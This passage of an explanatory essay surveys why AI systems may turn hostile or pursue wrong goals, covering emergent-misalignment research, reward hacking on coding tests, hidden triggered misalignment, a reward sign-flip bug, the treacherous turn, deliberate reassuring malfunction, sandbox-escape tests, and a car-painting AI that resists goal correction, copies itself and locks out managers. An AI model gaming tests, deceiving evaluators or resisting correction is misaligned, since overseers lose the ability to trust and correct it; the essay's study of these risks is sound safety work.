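The first detailed explanation came from OpenAI, and it resembles the one from Schneier's reader. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and then trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, with sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the correct sets did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

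Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. This makes accidents a greater concern, because developers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

Wang and colleagues then analysed the models with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training, picked out the 1,000 features (of 2.1 million) whose activity had grown most, and tested the effect of turning each one up or down. Ten features controlled misaligned behaviour most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on passages where morally questionable characters are speaking. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and turning it down in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

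The proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters in pre-training, some of them nasty. Training it on bad advice makes it more likely to answer as the kind of character who would give that advice, and such a character would also behave badly in other ways.

A few examples of insecure code might be enough to make malice the likelier explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the assistant it is playing is malicious. A malicious assistant leaves an unannounced security hole 90% of the time, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake 10% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malice by nine, so after three examples they are 729 to 99, a probability of about 88%. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the examples are not evidence of malice and the odds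 don't change. Fine-tuning does not literally do this calculation, but the calculation gives the right result for both the main experiment and the security-class control.

Misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a model on scores instead of written examples. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each, and trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that gave high scores to wrong answers. This tested whether the earlier models had simply copied malice from their examples, which another AI model had written under instructions to be wrong. A score carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so the researchers suggested that training was drawing on something already present in the model. In some cases, a "bad boy" persona appeared in the reasoning that o3-mini writes out before it answers.

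These models also became less coherent as the training went on, so Wang and colleagues measured the latest version of each model from before its incoherence passed a set limit. More of the same defective training made the models both more hostile and less coherent.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds more direct evidence that the bad character exists before fine-tuning. It identifies a small set of directions in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a freely available model, that were already present and seemed to be responsible for the misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad data normally produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, but blocking those directions during the same training reduced the rate to 0.0%. Adding the directions to a model that had received no bad training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These figures come from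 a single model, but they are hard to explain if fine-tuning had to create the hostility from nothing.

It is still not obvious why a model would learn more than the narrow lesson of writing insecure code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that the broad change in behavior is more stable and fits the training examples better than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various learning schedules but found no convincing case of a model that learned the examples equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They could also use the model's internal activity before the bad training to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers.

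*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects that explanations like this one depend on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as an open question, partly because researchers have used different models and training methods, which makes it hard to test explanations against each other. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

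That last problem matters for the comparison between failed and hostile AI, because some of the answers that researchers have counted as malicious may come from models that fine-tuning had damaged. Damage is unlikely to explain all of these answers, however. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues (2025) in which fairly small models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent.

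### Cheating on tests

In all these experiments, somebody deliberately made the training data or the grading bad. A more natural source is *reward hacking*, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a coding model might make a program quit before the tests run, so that no test fails.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes of this kind. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. Jose and Stastny then got a similar result with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hinted in the prompt at ways to cheat. In most runs the model learned to cheat, eventually almost every time, and its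 misalignment rose as the cheating began. Its misalignment did not rise this way in the runs where it never learned to cheat.

In one of their tests, the model plays an assistant at a trading firm. The firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and the model has a chance to frame someone. Framing someone is closer to hostility than giving an unpleasant answer about making money, because it means picking out a person and acting against them, although only in a made-up scenario.

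Other results are milder. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The effect seems to depend on the model, the training and what the researchers count as misalignment.

Reward hacking starts as an ordinary misspecified goal. The makers want working programs but reward programs that pass the tests, and nobody intends any harm. If reward hacking can spread into deceiving and framing people, then a misspecified goal can lead to something like hostility, and counting the two as unrelated outcomes misses this connection.

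### How well the remedies work

Emergent misalignment would be a smaller worry if developers could easily remove it, and at first it seemed they could. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and training it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%.

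Diluting the bad data also seemed to help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models whose training data was half harmful advice and half ordinary chat. Only one showed significant misalignment, at 18% (±8 points). This was encouraging because a company that accidentally lets in some bad data will normally have plenty of good data too.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that these treatments can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. With 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as a piece of Python text, which made the questions look a little like the insecure code examples, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was 22.3%.

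A model trained on 80% normal recipes and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient gave a stranger result. It showed no misalignment on ordinary questions. Its replies were harmless when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good data worked better. After 10,000 helpful examples, the rate with the Python formatting fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. Dubiński and colleagues also retested the security-class control. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. A legitimate reason for the insecure code therefore protects some models much less than the original experiment suggested.

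*Inoculation prompting* builds on that control. During training, the developers tell the model that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that it has less reason to take on a bad character. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models that cheated with permission ended up about as well aligned as models that never cheated. But they note that Golechha and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, saw no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that the permission can itself become a trigger for misaligned behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt saying that this was its role. When the same prompt appeared later, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% to 22% of the time, depending on whether it had learned from its own false answers or another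 model's.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare a model before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning, but its stated opinions poorly predicted how later training would change it. When it learned to cheat, it became *more* misaligned than models without the preparation, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36.

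A model that behaves well until a particular topic comes up, such as fishing, may pass every test its developers think of. Even if this kind of defect is much rarer than a crash, it is harder to catch, because developers usually notice crashes.

### A reward with the wrong sign

A system can also come to work against people without learning to imitate a villain from its training text. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people liked. Human raters compared several continuations of a passage, and a second model learned to predict their preferences. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write text with high predicted ratings.

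A model trained only to please a rating model may discover gibberish that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the original GPT-2. For a passage *x* and a continuation *y*, the full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where *r* is the predicted rating, *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, *ρ* is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives to it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

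A change to the code reversed the sign of the rating. The researchers say that this alone would usually have led to incoherent text, but the same bug also affected the sign of the penalty. The model was in effect maximising −r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)], which meant producing the worst-rated text it could while still writing natural English. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced little else. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem when the training had finished.

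The GPT-2 bug wasted one training run. But if a similar bug reversed the goal of a much more capable AI meant to maximise human welfare, that AI would aim to harm people. It would therefore count as hostile, even without resentment or an instinct for revenge.

The argument from evolved complexity does not cover sign errors. A random error is very unlikely to create a detailed understanding of what hurts people. But builders who want an AI to help people have to give it a detailed understanding of what helps them, which contains most of the same information. An error then only has to change a plus to a minus to make the AI hostile.

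### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has argued that the most dangerous goals may be those that come close to human values without quite matching them. An AI that cares only about making paperclips might kill everyone for their atoms, but it has little reason to keep anybody alive in misery. An AI with almost the right values cares about living beings and might fill the future with them, which could cause suffering on an enormous scale if it is wrong about what makes their lives good. Yudkowsky described an AI like this in 1998, one that keeps people alive for trillions of years and forbids them to relieve their boredom.

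If Tomasik is right, progress on alignment could make things worse before it makes them better, depending on how likely and how bad near misses are. In a hypothetical case with no work on alignment, there is a 90% chance of an AI with an unrelated goal that kills everyone and a 10% chance of success. With the work, the chances are 50% for the unrelated goal, 45% for success and 5% for a near miss. If extinction counts as −1 and success as +1, the work is worth doing unless a near miss is more than 15 times as bad as extinction. Somebody who gives priority to preventing suffering may well think a near miss is that bad, but somebody who regards extinction as about the worst thing that could happen will not.

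The probabilities are also open to dispute. Human values have many parts, and most ways of getting one slightly wrong would probably lead to a dull or empty future rather than an agonising one, since lasting misery for huge numbers of people is a fairly specific outcome. The best reply is the sign error, a small mistake that would turn the intended goal into a very bad one.

A reversed goal may also be easy to spot. Ziegler and colleagues understood what had happened once they looked at the model's text, and they could start again. This is reassuring if people can examine weak versions of a system before they build a strong one. It is less reassuring in a hard takeoff, or if the fault appears only in particular situations, such as fishing trips.

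Yudkowsky later suggested building AIs so that no small error could lead to an outcome worse than extinction. He discussed a patch that would add a rule to an AI's goal saying that the worst possible event is for a meaningless string of characters to appear on paper. If a bug reversed the whole goal, the AI would then devote itself to printing the string instead of hurting people. The patch would fail if the bug reversed only the part about human welfare, because the AI would avoid the string and hurt people anyway.

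Someone who accepts the near-miss argument would still find it hard to keep AI far from human values. Language models learn from human writing, so they already represent a great deal about what people want and what hurts them. For these systems, the practical lesson is to check signs, ratings and training data very carefully.

The 2001 argument still holds for hand-written programs, the kind it addressed. A slip in the code will not produce a vengeful machine, because revenge has too many parts to arise from a slip. The argument holds less well for a system that has learned from human text or contains a detailed measure of human welfare, since a defect in training can turn what the system already contains into hostile behaviour. Even so, the GPT-2 bug did its damage only because the penalty that kept the text close to ordinary English still worked. Without that penalty, Ziegler and colleagues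 would have expected the reversed rating to produce gibberish.

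## Why most defects leave a system that does not work

According to the *small-target argument*, a mistake in designing an AI will probably lead to one that isn't intelligent, because very few of the possible designs are. Similarly, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, and most possible computer programs do nothing useful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI depends on 1,000 design decisions, that its builders get each one right 99% of the time, and that a single wrong decision ruins it. They will get all 1,000 right about once in 23,000 attempts. We can predict this without knowing what the mistakes will be.

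Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Creating Friendly AI* with a story about a one-celled creature whose genetic material is struck by a cosmic ray. The damage usually kills the creature or leaves it sterile. Very rarely it helps, for instance by making its membrane twitch so that the creature drifts away from its crowded neighbours and finds more food.

But many systems can survive a wrong decision. The same story includes an adding machine for which reaching the number 67 is useful. It has a separate reflex for each number it meets, adding 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and so on. If the reflex for 61 wrongly adds 8, the machine overshoots there but still handles every other number correctly. Engineers often build in this kind of tolerance. Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to survive radiation damage to the hardware and any number of programming errors. Such tolerance makes crashes rarer, but it could protect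 a wrong goal as well as a right one.

The effect of an error also depends on where in the system it occurs. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on AI risk in 2014, asked in *Superintelligence 12* how anyone could tell whether a poorly designed AI would just not work or would accidentally take over the world. Her example was a satellite navigation device. If a driver types in the wrong address, the device competently guides her to the wrong place. If someone wires the device wrongly, it probably won't work at all. The small-target argument is about mistakes like the wiring, whereas a misspecified goal is more like the wrong address.

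It can be hard to tell in advance whether a mistake will stop a system from working or leave it working toward the wrong goal. The bug that reversed GPT-2's reward was a coding error, which seems like the first kind of mistake, but it had the second effect.

### Random designs and real ones

In spring 2011, Geoff Anders of Leverage Research tried to convince two classes of undergraduates that an AI would kill everyone. The LessWrong post *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness* contains his account of the experiment. After three sessions, the students expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have a larger and worse impact than they had before.

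One step in his argument was that almost any goal would be catastrophic for humans if an AGI with an overwhelming impact on the world pursued it. A commenter objected that "almost any" computer program crashes, but it doesn't follow that the programs people use will crash. Somebody replied that most programs do crash, but programmers keep testing and repairing them before anyone else sees them. The first commenter agreed that people select programs this way, and said that was why a randomly chosen program is a poor guide to real ones.

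This objection also weakens the small-target argument, since builders do not choose AI designs at random either. But anyone who wants to count possible designs should count goals as well. Designs that are intelligent are a small target, and designs that are both intelligent and good for people are a smaller target inside it. A project that misses the larger target produces a dud, while one that hits only the larger target produces a working system that has the wrong goal or is hostile.

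### An AI that chooses incoherently

Even an AI with excellent parts will fail if nothing makes its actions work together. Suppose Yudkowsky's alphabetical AI, which always takes the option that comes first in alphabetical order, controls a building's heating. If its options are "cool the room" and "heat the room", it cools the room. A minute later, the options may be "raise the temperature" and "reduce the temperature", so it raises the temperature and undoes its own work.

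An AI with a goal avoids this by valuing each step according to what it will probably lead to. In one of Yudkowsky's calculations, an event has an 83% chance of leading to an action worth 14.81, so the AI values the event at 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the action's value falls to 10.06, the event's value falls to 8.35. The AI therefore puts less effort into steps that have become less useful, and the steps it takes tend to support each other.

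If the AI rewrites itself, the alphabetical rule also chooses changes to its code, and each change affects the program that makes the next one. The AI could soon destroy itself, or end up producing a string of error messages, which Yudkowsky called "effective stasis". Much milder faults can also add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of leaving the AI in working order, the AI has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

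A self-modifying AI can last longer if it discards bad changes, as Eurisko did with its faulty rules, but it then needs a fairly steady standard for what counts as bad. If Yudkowsky was right, an AI that gets through many rewrites will probably have some consistent aim. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a powerful AI would be randomly destructive, though its aim could still differ from the one its makers wanted.

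The argument also concerns an extreme case, and he offered no experiment to support it. Researchers have since measured milder incoherence in language models, most of which do not rewrite their own code. An AI might be coherent about most things and disordered about a few, and many people like that do a lot of damage.

### An AI without motivation

In 2010, the LessWrong post *What I would like the SIAI to publish* asked the Singularity Institute for AI to explain its warnings with explicit probabilities, including how likely an unfriendly AI was compared with a friendly or "abulic" one. *Abulic* here means unable to make decisions or act independently, like the mind that den Otter expected to sit there and do nothing.

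An abulic AI might understand the world very well and still do nothing, because no outcome matters to it. It would be a non-working failure, but perhaps only briefly, because its makers would soon notice that it was idle and try to give it a goal, which might be a bad one.

An AI can also seem to lack the will to act when it doesn't. In *Superintelligence*, a book on the prospects and dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, Bostrom (2014) considers an AI whose goal is to maximise its own reward signal. It may learn to set the signal directly to its highest value. Bostrom thinks a sufficiently powerful AI might then go on acquiring resources to protect the signal from interruption, just as a heroin addict who has lost interest in everything else still tries to secure his supply.

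Ben Goertzel commented on the 2010 post that a formal version of the Institute's argument would not support a confident conclusion either way, because the probabilities of its premises were too uncertain. Another commenter said that any figures would be order-of-magnitude guesses and would just give opponents something to attack. The author replied that he wanted formulas that people could put their own numbers into.

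### What repetition does

Suppose people make a series of independent attempts to build a powerful AI. Each attempt fails harmlessly with probability *f*, produces a working system with harmful goals with probability *h*, or produces one that works as intended with probability *s*, where *f* + *h* + *s* = 1. Abulic AIs count as harmless failures, and harmful goals can be either hostile or merely wrong. Suppose also that the first working system determines the outcome, because nobody can stop it if it is harmful, and it prevents later harm if it is not.

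For the first working system to be a harmful one on attempt *k*, the previous *k* − 1 attempts must all fail. This has probability *f*ᵏ⁻¹ × *h*. Adding up these probabilities for the first *n* attempts gives

P(harm within *n* attempts) = [*h* / (*h* + *s*)] × (1 − *f*ⁿ)

The part in square brackets is the probability that the first working system is harmful, and the rest is the probability that at least one system has worked by attempt *n*.

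Suppose *f* is 0.95, *h* is 0.04 and *s* is 0.01. A single attempt is about 24 times as likely to fail harmlessly as to do harm, but the first working system is harmful with probability 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.8. The chances change as follows:

| Attempts | Nothing has worked yet | First working system was harmful | First working system was as intended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
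| 10 | 59.9% | 32.1% | 8.0% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 73.8% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 79.5% | 19.9% |

In the long run, the failure rate does not change the chance of harm. If 99.9% of attempts failed and the remaining 0.1% were split in the same way, the first working system would still be harmful with probability 0.8, but it would take longer to arrive. The chance that at least one system has worked reaches 50% after about 14 attempts in the original case and about 700 in this one.

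The assumption that a good system prevents later harm is optimistic. If people kept making independent attempts after a success, the chance of at least one harmful system within 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. If fifty teams use a method that can't work, their attempts are more like one attempt than fifty. If they build on each other's progress, the failure rate may fall quickly.

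The values of *h* and *s* are also invented, so the 74% is not a forecast. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a review of Bostrom's book and other work, Goertzel (2015) complained that people often treat arguments that the worst cases would be terrible as if they showed that those cases were likely. He also thought that the dangers of reward-maximising AIs came from that approach, not from AI in general. If so, *h* could be much lower for other designs, even if they failed just as often.

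### Benign and malignant failures

Bostrom agrees that most failed projects will not be catastrophic. He calls a failure *benign* if it does not cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. For example, a project might run out of money, or a seed AI might fail to improve itself enough. He expects many such failures before anyone builds a superintelligence.

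A *malignant* failure causes an existential catastrophe. Nobody can try again afterwards, so Bostrom says that the number of malignant failures will be "either zero or one". He also says that only a project that got a great many things right could build a machine powerful enough to cause such a catastrophe.

Benign failures include more than systems that do not work. A driverless truck that crashes into oncoming traffic is a benign failure by this definition, even though it would probably hurt people in the other cars.

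A malignant failure can't be followed by another attempt, so people who look back at the history of AI will never find one. Its absence therefore doesn't show that AI projects fail safely. In the model above, the probability of 30 harmless failures in a row is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, whether harmful systems are four times as common as good ones or four times as rare. A long series of harmless failures suggests that the failure rate is high, but by itself is not enough to infer the goals of the first AI that works.

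### What failed attempts can teach

Builders try to find out why their attempts failed. Suppose they learn enough to change the ratio of harmful systems to good ones from 4:1 to 1:4. The probability that the first working system is harmful then falls from 0.8 to 0.2, even if 95% of attempts still fail. This is a good reply to the calculation, and a high failure rate makes it stronger, because builders get more practice before anything dangerous exists.

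The lessons have to come early enough, though. If the ratio changes after five attempts, the first working system has an overall probability of about 34% of being harmful. If it changes only after twenty, the probability is about 58%, because there is a 64% chance that something has already worked by then. With a failure rate of 99.9%, learning the same lesson after twenty attempts would reduce the probability to about 21%.

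The commenters on Anders's post argued about whether there would be time to learn from mistakes. One wrote that a seed AI would try to take over the world the first time anyone ran it, so nobody would have a chance to debug it. Another answered that it would almost certainly "crash quickly", and that people were very unlikely to build a dangerous AI without building many feeble ones first. Someone replied that in that case everyone would die, because if the code was that buggy, the first version with working intelligence was absurdly unlikely to also work well enough to be friendly.

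That reply is a reason not to treat the failure rate as independent of the ratio of harmful to good systems, since a team whose programs constantly crash may well be careless about goals too. But it leaves out that programmers fix bugs between versions, so the first version that works could be much less buggy than the first version they ran. The disagreement is about whether programmers will find the mistakes in the system's goals along with the mistakes that make it crash.

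An AI may not help correct mistakes in its own goals. In an example based on *Creating Friendly AI*, an AI has the goal of wetting a sponge but believes that fire will do this. It sets the sponge on fire, sees that it isn't wet, and tries water next time. If the AI's goal is mistakenly a burnt sponge, the fire achieves that goal, so somebody else has to notice the mistake.

### Whether a weak AI shows its goals

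The makers would probably notice an AI that did not work. But a weak AI with the wrong goal may best achieve it by doing what its makers want. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers, has a delightful personality and earns money, and it gets better at all this as it becomes more capable. Then it works out that it could make the sponsor happier by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain. The goal was wrong from the start, but even a careful tester might have seen no sign of this, because the AI had not been hiding anything.

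A more intelligent AI may also hide its goal deliberately. In what Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then begins to reshape the world according to its own goals once it is strong enough. He reasons that friendly and unfriendly AIs both have a motive to behave well under test, since good behaviour gets them released. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence about what a sufficiently clever AI will do later. A more recent survey of AI dangers, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), argues that an AI would defeat its own purpose by revealing misaligned goals while people could still modify it or shut it down. It compares this with King Lear, who asked his daughters to declare how much they loved him before he divided his kingdom among them, a test the two eldest could pass by making good speeches.

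Bostrom suggests that an AI might malfunction on purpose. If it expects its makers to replace it with a different design that has a similar goal, it may not mind being shut down. It could then fail in an interesting and reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it think they have learned something and mistakenly trust the next system more.

This requires an AI that can predict how a team of engineers will interpret its failure. Many weaker AIs would presumably have wrong goals but be unable to disguise them. People could learn from these AIs which methods lead to bad goals, if the takeoff is slow enough and somebody looks closely at what the AIs are trying to do.

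Present language models offer some evidence for both sides. Some faults of this kind do show in fairly weak systems. Models with emergent misalignment openly told researchers that AIs should enslave humans, long before they were capable of doing it. But some of the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained looked harmless until a question resembled their bad training data, so a fault can evidently stay hidden even when the system has no plan to hide it.

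*Superintelligence 12* asks whether running an AI in a limited simulated world could let people see would-be malignant failures more than once and learn from them. One commenter proposed nesting simulations inside each other so that the AI would never know whether it had reached the real world. Another replied that the AI could find out by experiment. For example, two real mirrors facing each other produce a very long series of reflections, but a simulation stops calculating them after a certain number. A third commenter pointed out that this test works only if the AI knows what real physics is like.

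Such a test would have to be very good to make up for bad goals. In the example with four harmful systems to every good one, suppose the testers scrap every harmful system they detect and never scrap a good one. They would need to detect about 94% of the harmful systems to leave one harmful system for every four good ones. If they detected only half, the first system they released would have about a two in three chance of being harmful.

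### Errors that nobody can correct

Repairing a system with harmful goals may be better than scrapping it, because each repair removes a harmful system and adds a good one. If the makers could give the intended goals to three quarters of the harmful systems in the same example, this alone would change the ratio of harmful to good systems from 4:1 to 1:4. Repair depends on the makers noticing that a system needs correction and on the system letting them correct it.

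Yudkowsky demanded zero nonrecoverable errors in the first version of an AI that might take off. He listed this among his conservative assumptions for Friendly AI and contrasted it with the more relaxed view that someone could always pull the plug if the first version went wrong. He thought programmer error was nearly certain and wanted a design that could recover from it.

A crash is normally recoverable, since the programmers can restore an earlier version and try again. A subtle mistake in a goal is also recoverable, as long as the programmers can recognise it and the AI does not stop them from changing it. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on either condition. He conservatively assumed that an AI would probably succeed in hiding unFriendly thoughts if it tried. He also doubted that any amount of programming or training could make good goals last if the system that began the takeoff was too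 stupid. An early AI's stupidity therefore might not make it harmless, because an AI that can improve itself might still be too stupid to preserve the goals it was given.

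## How a working system with the wrong goal does harm

An AI's ability to preserve its goals does not make it safer if one of those goals is a mistake. The car painter, for example, resisted when its factory wanted red cars instead of green ones.

### Why the car painter resists

Suppose the factory will build another 100,000 cars. The AI compares accepting the new goal with resisting it, and judges both by its present goal because it has no other standard. If it accepts, it will paint every car red, so the expected number of green cars is zero. If it resists and has a 5% chance of getting its way, the expected number is 5,000, so it resists.

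Threatening to scrap the AI would not stop it from resisting. It would paint no green cars if it were scrapped, but it would also paint none if it were changed to want red ones, so by its own standard it loses nothing by risking being scrapped. A compromise might work better. If the managers offered to keep one car in five green, accepting would be worth 20,000 green cars, and the AI would resist only if it had more than a 20% chance of getting its way. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on the website of the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, mentions a similar deal, in which criminal AIs may agree to add respect for the law to their goals if this keeps them out of prison.

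According to *What is Friendly AI?*, the makers' mistake was to treat green paint as an end in itself. Painting cars green should have been a means of producing cars, and producing cars a means of satisfying people's desire for them. The AI should also have treated its goals as it treats facts. If a programmer tells it that the sky is blue, and the next day says that the sky is purple at night, a sensible AI changes its mind, because it believed the first statement only on the programmer's word. An AI that treated its goals this way would take the request for red cars as new information about what it had been trying to do all along.

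An AI's makers have to arrange early for its goals to be open to correction. An AI whose absolute goal is green cars will resist having that goal changed to red cars. It will also resist any change that opens its goals to correction, since that would lead to fewer green cars. The article compares this to the Y2K bug, where storing years as four digits is trivial for programmers who think of it in advance but very expensive afterwards.

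In 2001, the Singularity Institute thought the extra effort would be small compared with building a working goal system. Yudkowsky later became less confident, and in June 2006 he told Hibbard that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* he still considered correct, except perhaps a piece of standard mathematics.

### Subgoals that almost any goal produces

This reasoning doesn't depend on what the AI's goal is. An AI that wanted to cure malaria or prove theorems would also achieve less of its goal if somebody replaced the goal, so it would have the same reason to resist. Keeping its present goal is therefore an *instrumental subgoal*, one that is useful for almost any final goal.

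An AI whose goal is to paint cars green can't paint while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. It can paint more cars if it has more paint, money and factories, or if it gets better at planning, so it has a reason to pursue these too. Nobody has to program these subgoals, because an AI that can plan will find them by working out what would lead to more green cars.

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008) makes the best-known general argument of this kind. Omohundro expected advanced AIs to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He also expected almost all of them to protect their goals from modification, though he discussed some exceptions that would want to change theirs. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. The word is a little misleading because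 it suggests an urge like hunger. The car painter tries to stay switched on only because that helps it paint more cars green, and it would switch itself off if that led to more green cars.

Omohundro also thought AIs would protect the systems they use to measure success. Suppose the car-painting AI counts green cars with a camera, and someone puts a green filter over the lens. The filter raises the count without adding any green cars. An AI whose goal is more green cars will remove the filter, but one whose goal is only a higher count will leave it on and may have reason to stop anyone else from removing it.

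An AI can protect itself by making copies. *Rational agents have universal drives* points out that losing one copy matters less if there are many, and that an AI has a reason to spread them over a wide area. Each copy will usually still want to survive, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

A car-painting AI that aimed for green cars when its managers wanted another color might lock them out of the control room, hide copies of itself on other companies' computers and buy up the town's paint. It would look hostile to the people in the factory. But it would stop opposing the managers as soon as they decided they wanted green cars after all, whereas a hostile AI would still want to harm them. It would also ignore people who had nothing it could use and no means of interfering, though this is little comfort because a very powerful AI could find a use for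 almost anything people own.

To do any of this, the car painter needs only the ability to predict what its actions will lead to. Its makers built that in deliberately, because an AI without it would be much less useful.

Omohundro's claim is too broad if it covers every goal. An AI whose only goal is to paint the car in front of it green has no reason to care whether it will paint other cars red tomorrow. The argument applies to AIs that plan for distant results and are always better off with more of something. Even those AIs may not resist if they are too weak to have any chance of winning, or if their makers have given them other goals that resistance would harm.

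### Choosing the wrong target and missing the right one

In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished two ways to end up with such an AI. In a *philosophical failure*, the builders choose the wrong target, so the AI does no good even if it works as they planned. In a *technical failure*, the AI runs the code as written, but the code does not do what the builders think it does.

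His example of a philosophical failure was an AI programmed to bring about communism. Many honest and intelligent people in the late nineteenth century believed that communism would make everyone better off. If they had built an AI with communism as its goal, it would have kept pursuing communism even after the evidence turned against that belief. They would have done better to give it the goal of making people better off and let it work out whether communism would help. Similarly, a chess program that only repeats moves its programmer has chosen can't play better than the programmer, so the programmer has to specify what counts as winning and let the program search for moves.

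The car painter is a philosophical failure of the same kind, because its makers turned a means into an end.

The usual example of a technical failure is a story about the US Army, in which researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did very well on their photographs, but they had taken the ones with tanks on cloudy days and the ones without tanks on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise cloudy days. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, admitted that the story may be apocryphal, since he could not find a first-hand report. He added that such failures are a major practical concern for people who build neural networks.

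In a commentary published with the 2012 text, Colin Allen wrote that nobody could fault the advice to avoid both kinds of failure, but that it was about as useful as telling a stockbroker to buy low and sell high. He also pointed out that engineers repeatedly test and refine their designs, and that different ways of building AI are likely to fail differently. The tank story partly supports his point about testing, since a few photographs of tanks in sunshine would have exposed the problem.

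The two kinds of failure can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose someone builds an AI that maximises smiles. If the builder thinks smiles are what matters, the failure is philosophical. The failure is technical if the builder cares about happiness and expects an AI trained on smiling faces to pursue happiness too. Hibbard and Yudkowsky spent much of June 2006 arguing over a case like this.

### Tiny smiling faces

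Hibbard's proposal, published in 2001, was to first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. People would then hard-wire the result of this learning into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Human happiness would reinforce such a machine's behaviour, and unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' learning programs predict prices, and would act on its predictions.

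Yudkowsky asked whether the recogniser would respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face as it would to a real smile. If it did, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smileys, since it could make far more of them than it could make happy people. Yudkowsky explained that earlier training would not prevent this, because the young AI could not make such smileys and nobody would have had reason to teach it that they don't count. Once it could make them, they would far outnumber its makers' frowns.

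In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) said Yudkowsky contradicted himself by assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Hibbard thought even the simple neural networks of the time could learn to tell them apart, and complained that Yudkowsky cared more about drama than truth.

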